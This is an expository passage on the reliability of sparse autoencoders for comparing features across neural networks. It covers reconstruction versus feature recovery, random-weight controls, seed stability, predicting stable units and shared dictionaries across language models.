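An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so a comparison based on SAEs may reveal little about the rare ones.

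An SAE can also reconstruct its input almost as well as one trained on far more data, even though few of their units match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% of units matched under a strict rule. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that units match in the limit of unlimited data if several conditions hold, including that all the best solutions contain the same features. The proof gives no guarantee if that condition fails, even with unlimited data.

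An untrained SAE is a fairly weak control, because it has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues used stricter controls, in which they fixed some parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. On real language models, these partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on standard tests of interpretability (0.87 for the partly random SAEs against 0.90), of finding concepts in a few units (0.69 against 0.72) and of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If two networks' units match equally well with partly random SAEs, the match is not evidence that training recovered shared features.

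Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than scores for automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few units were stable, although automatic descriptions of the units could still score well. The SAEs being compared must be trained with different seeds, however. Paulo and Belrose report that a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models used the same seed throughout, which probably inflated the matches that another study found between adjacent layers.

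Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues found a way to predict which units are stable from a single SAE. Their predictor uses six statistics and separated stable units from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The most predictive statistic was how close a unit's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Units in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models and, after rescaling the statistics, on GPT-2. It can help researchers choose units for a comparison, but they still need a second SAE to measure the ceiling.

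### Training one dictionary for several networks

Another way to avoid mismatched dictionaries is to train a single one for all the networks, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did for vision models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given dictionary unit is meant to represent the same feature in all of them. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its units' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs whose units were matched after training.

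That comparison favors the shared dictionary, because its training rewards agreement between the models. If the active units are also selected jointly, the same units are active in every model, and part of the correlation reflects only that joint selection. Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected units separately for each model. An earlier method had the highest correlations under joint selection but lower correlations than SharedSAE under separate selection. A shared dictionary makes it easy to describe several models in the same terms, but separately trained SAEs are a stricter test of whether networks developed the same features independently.
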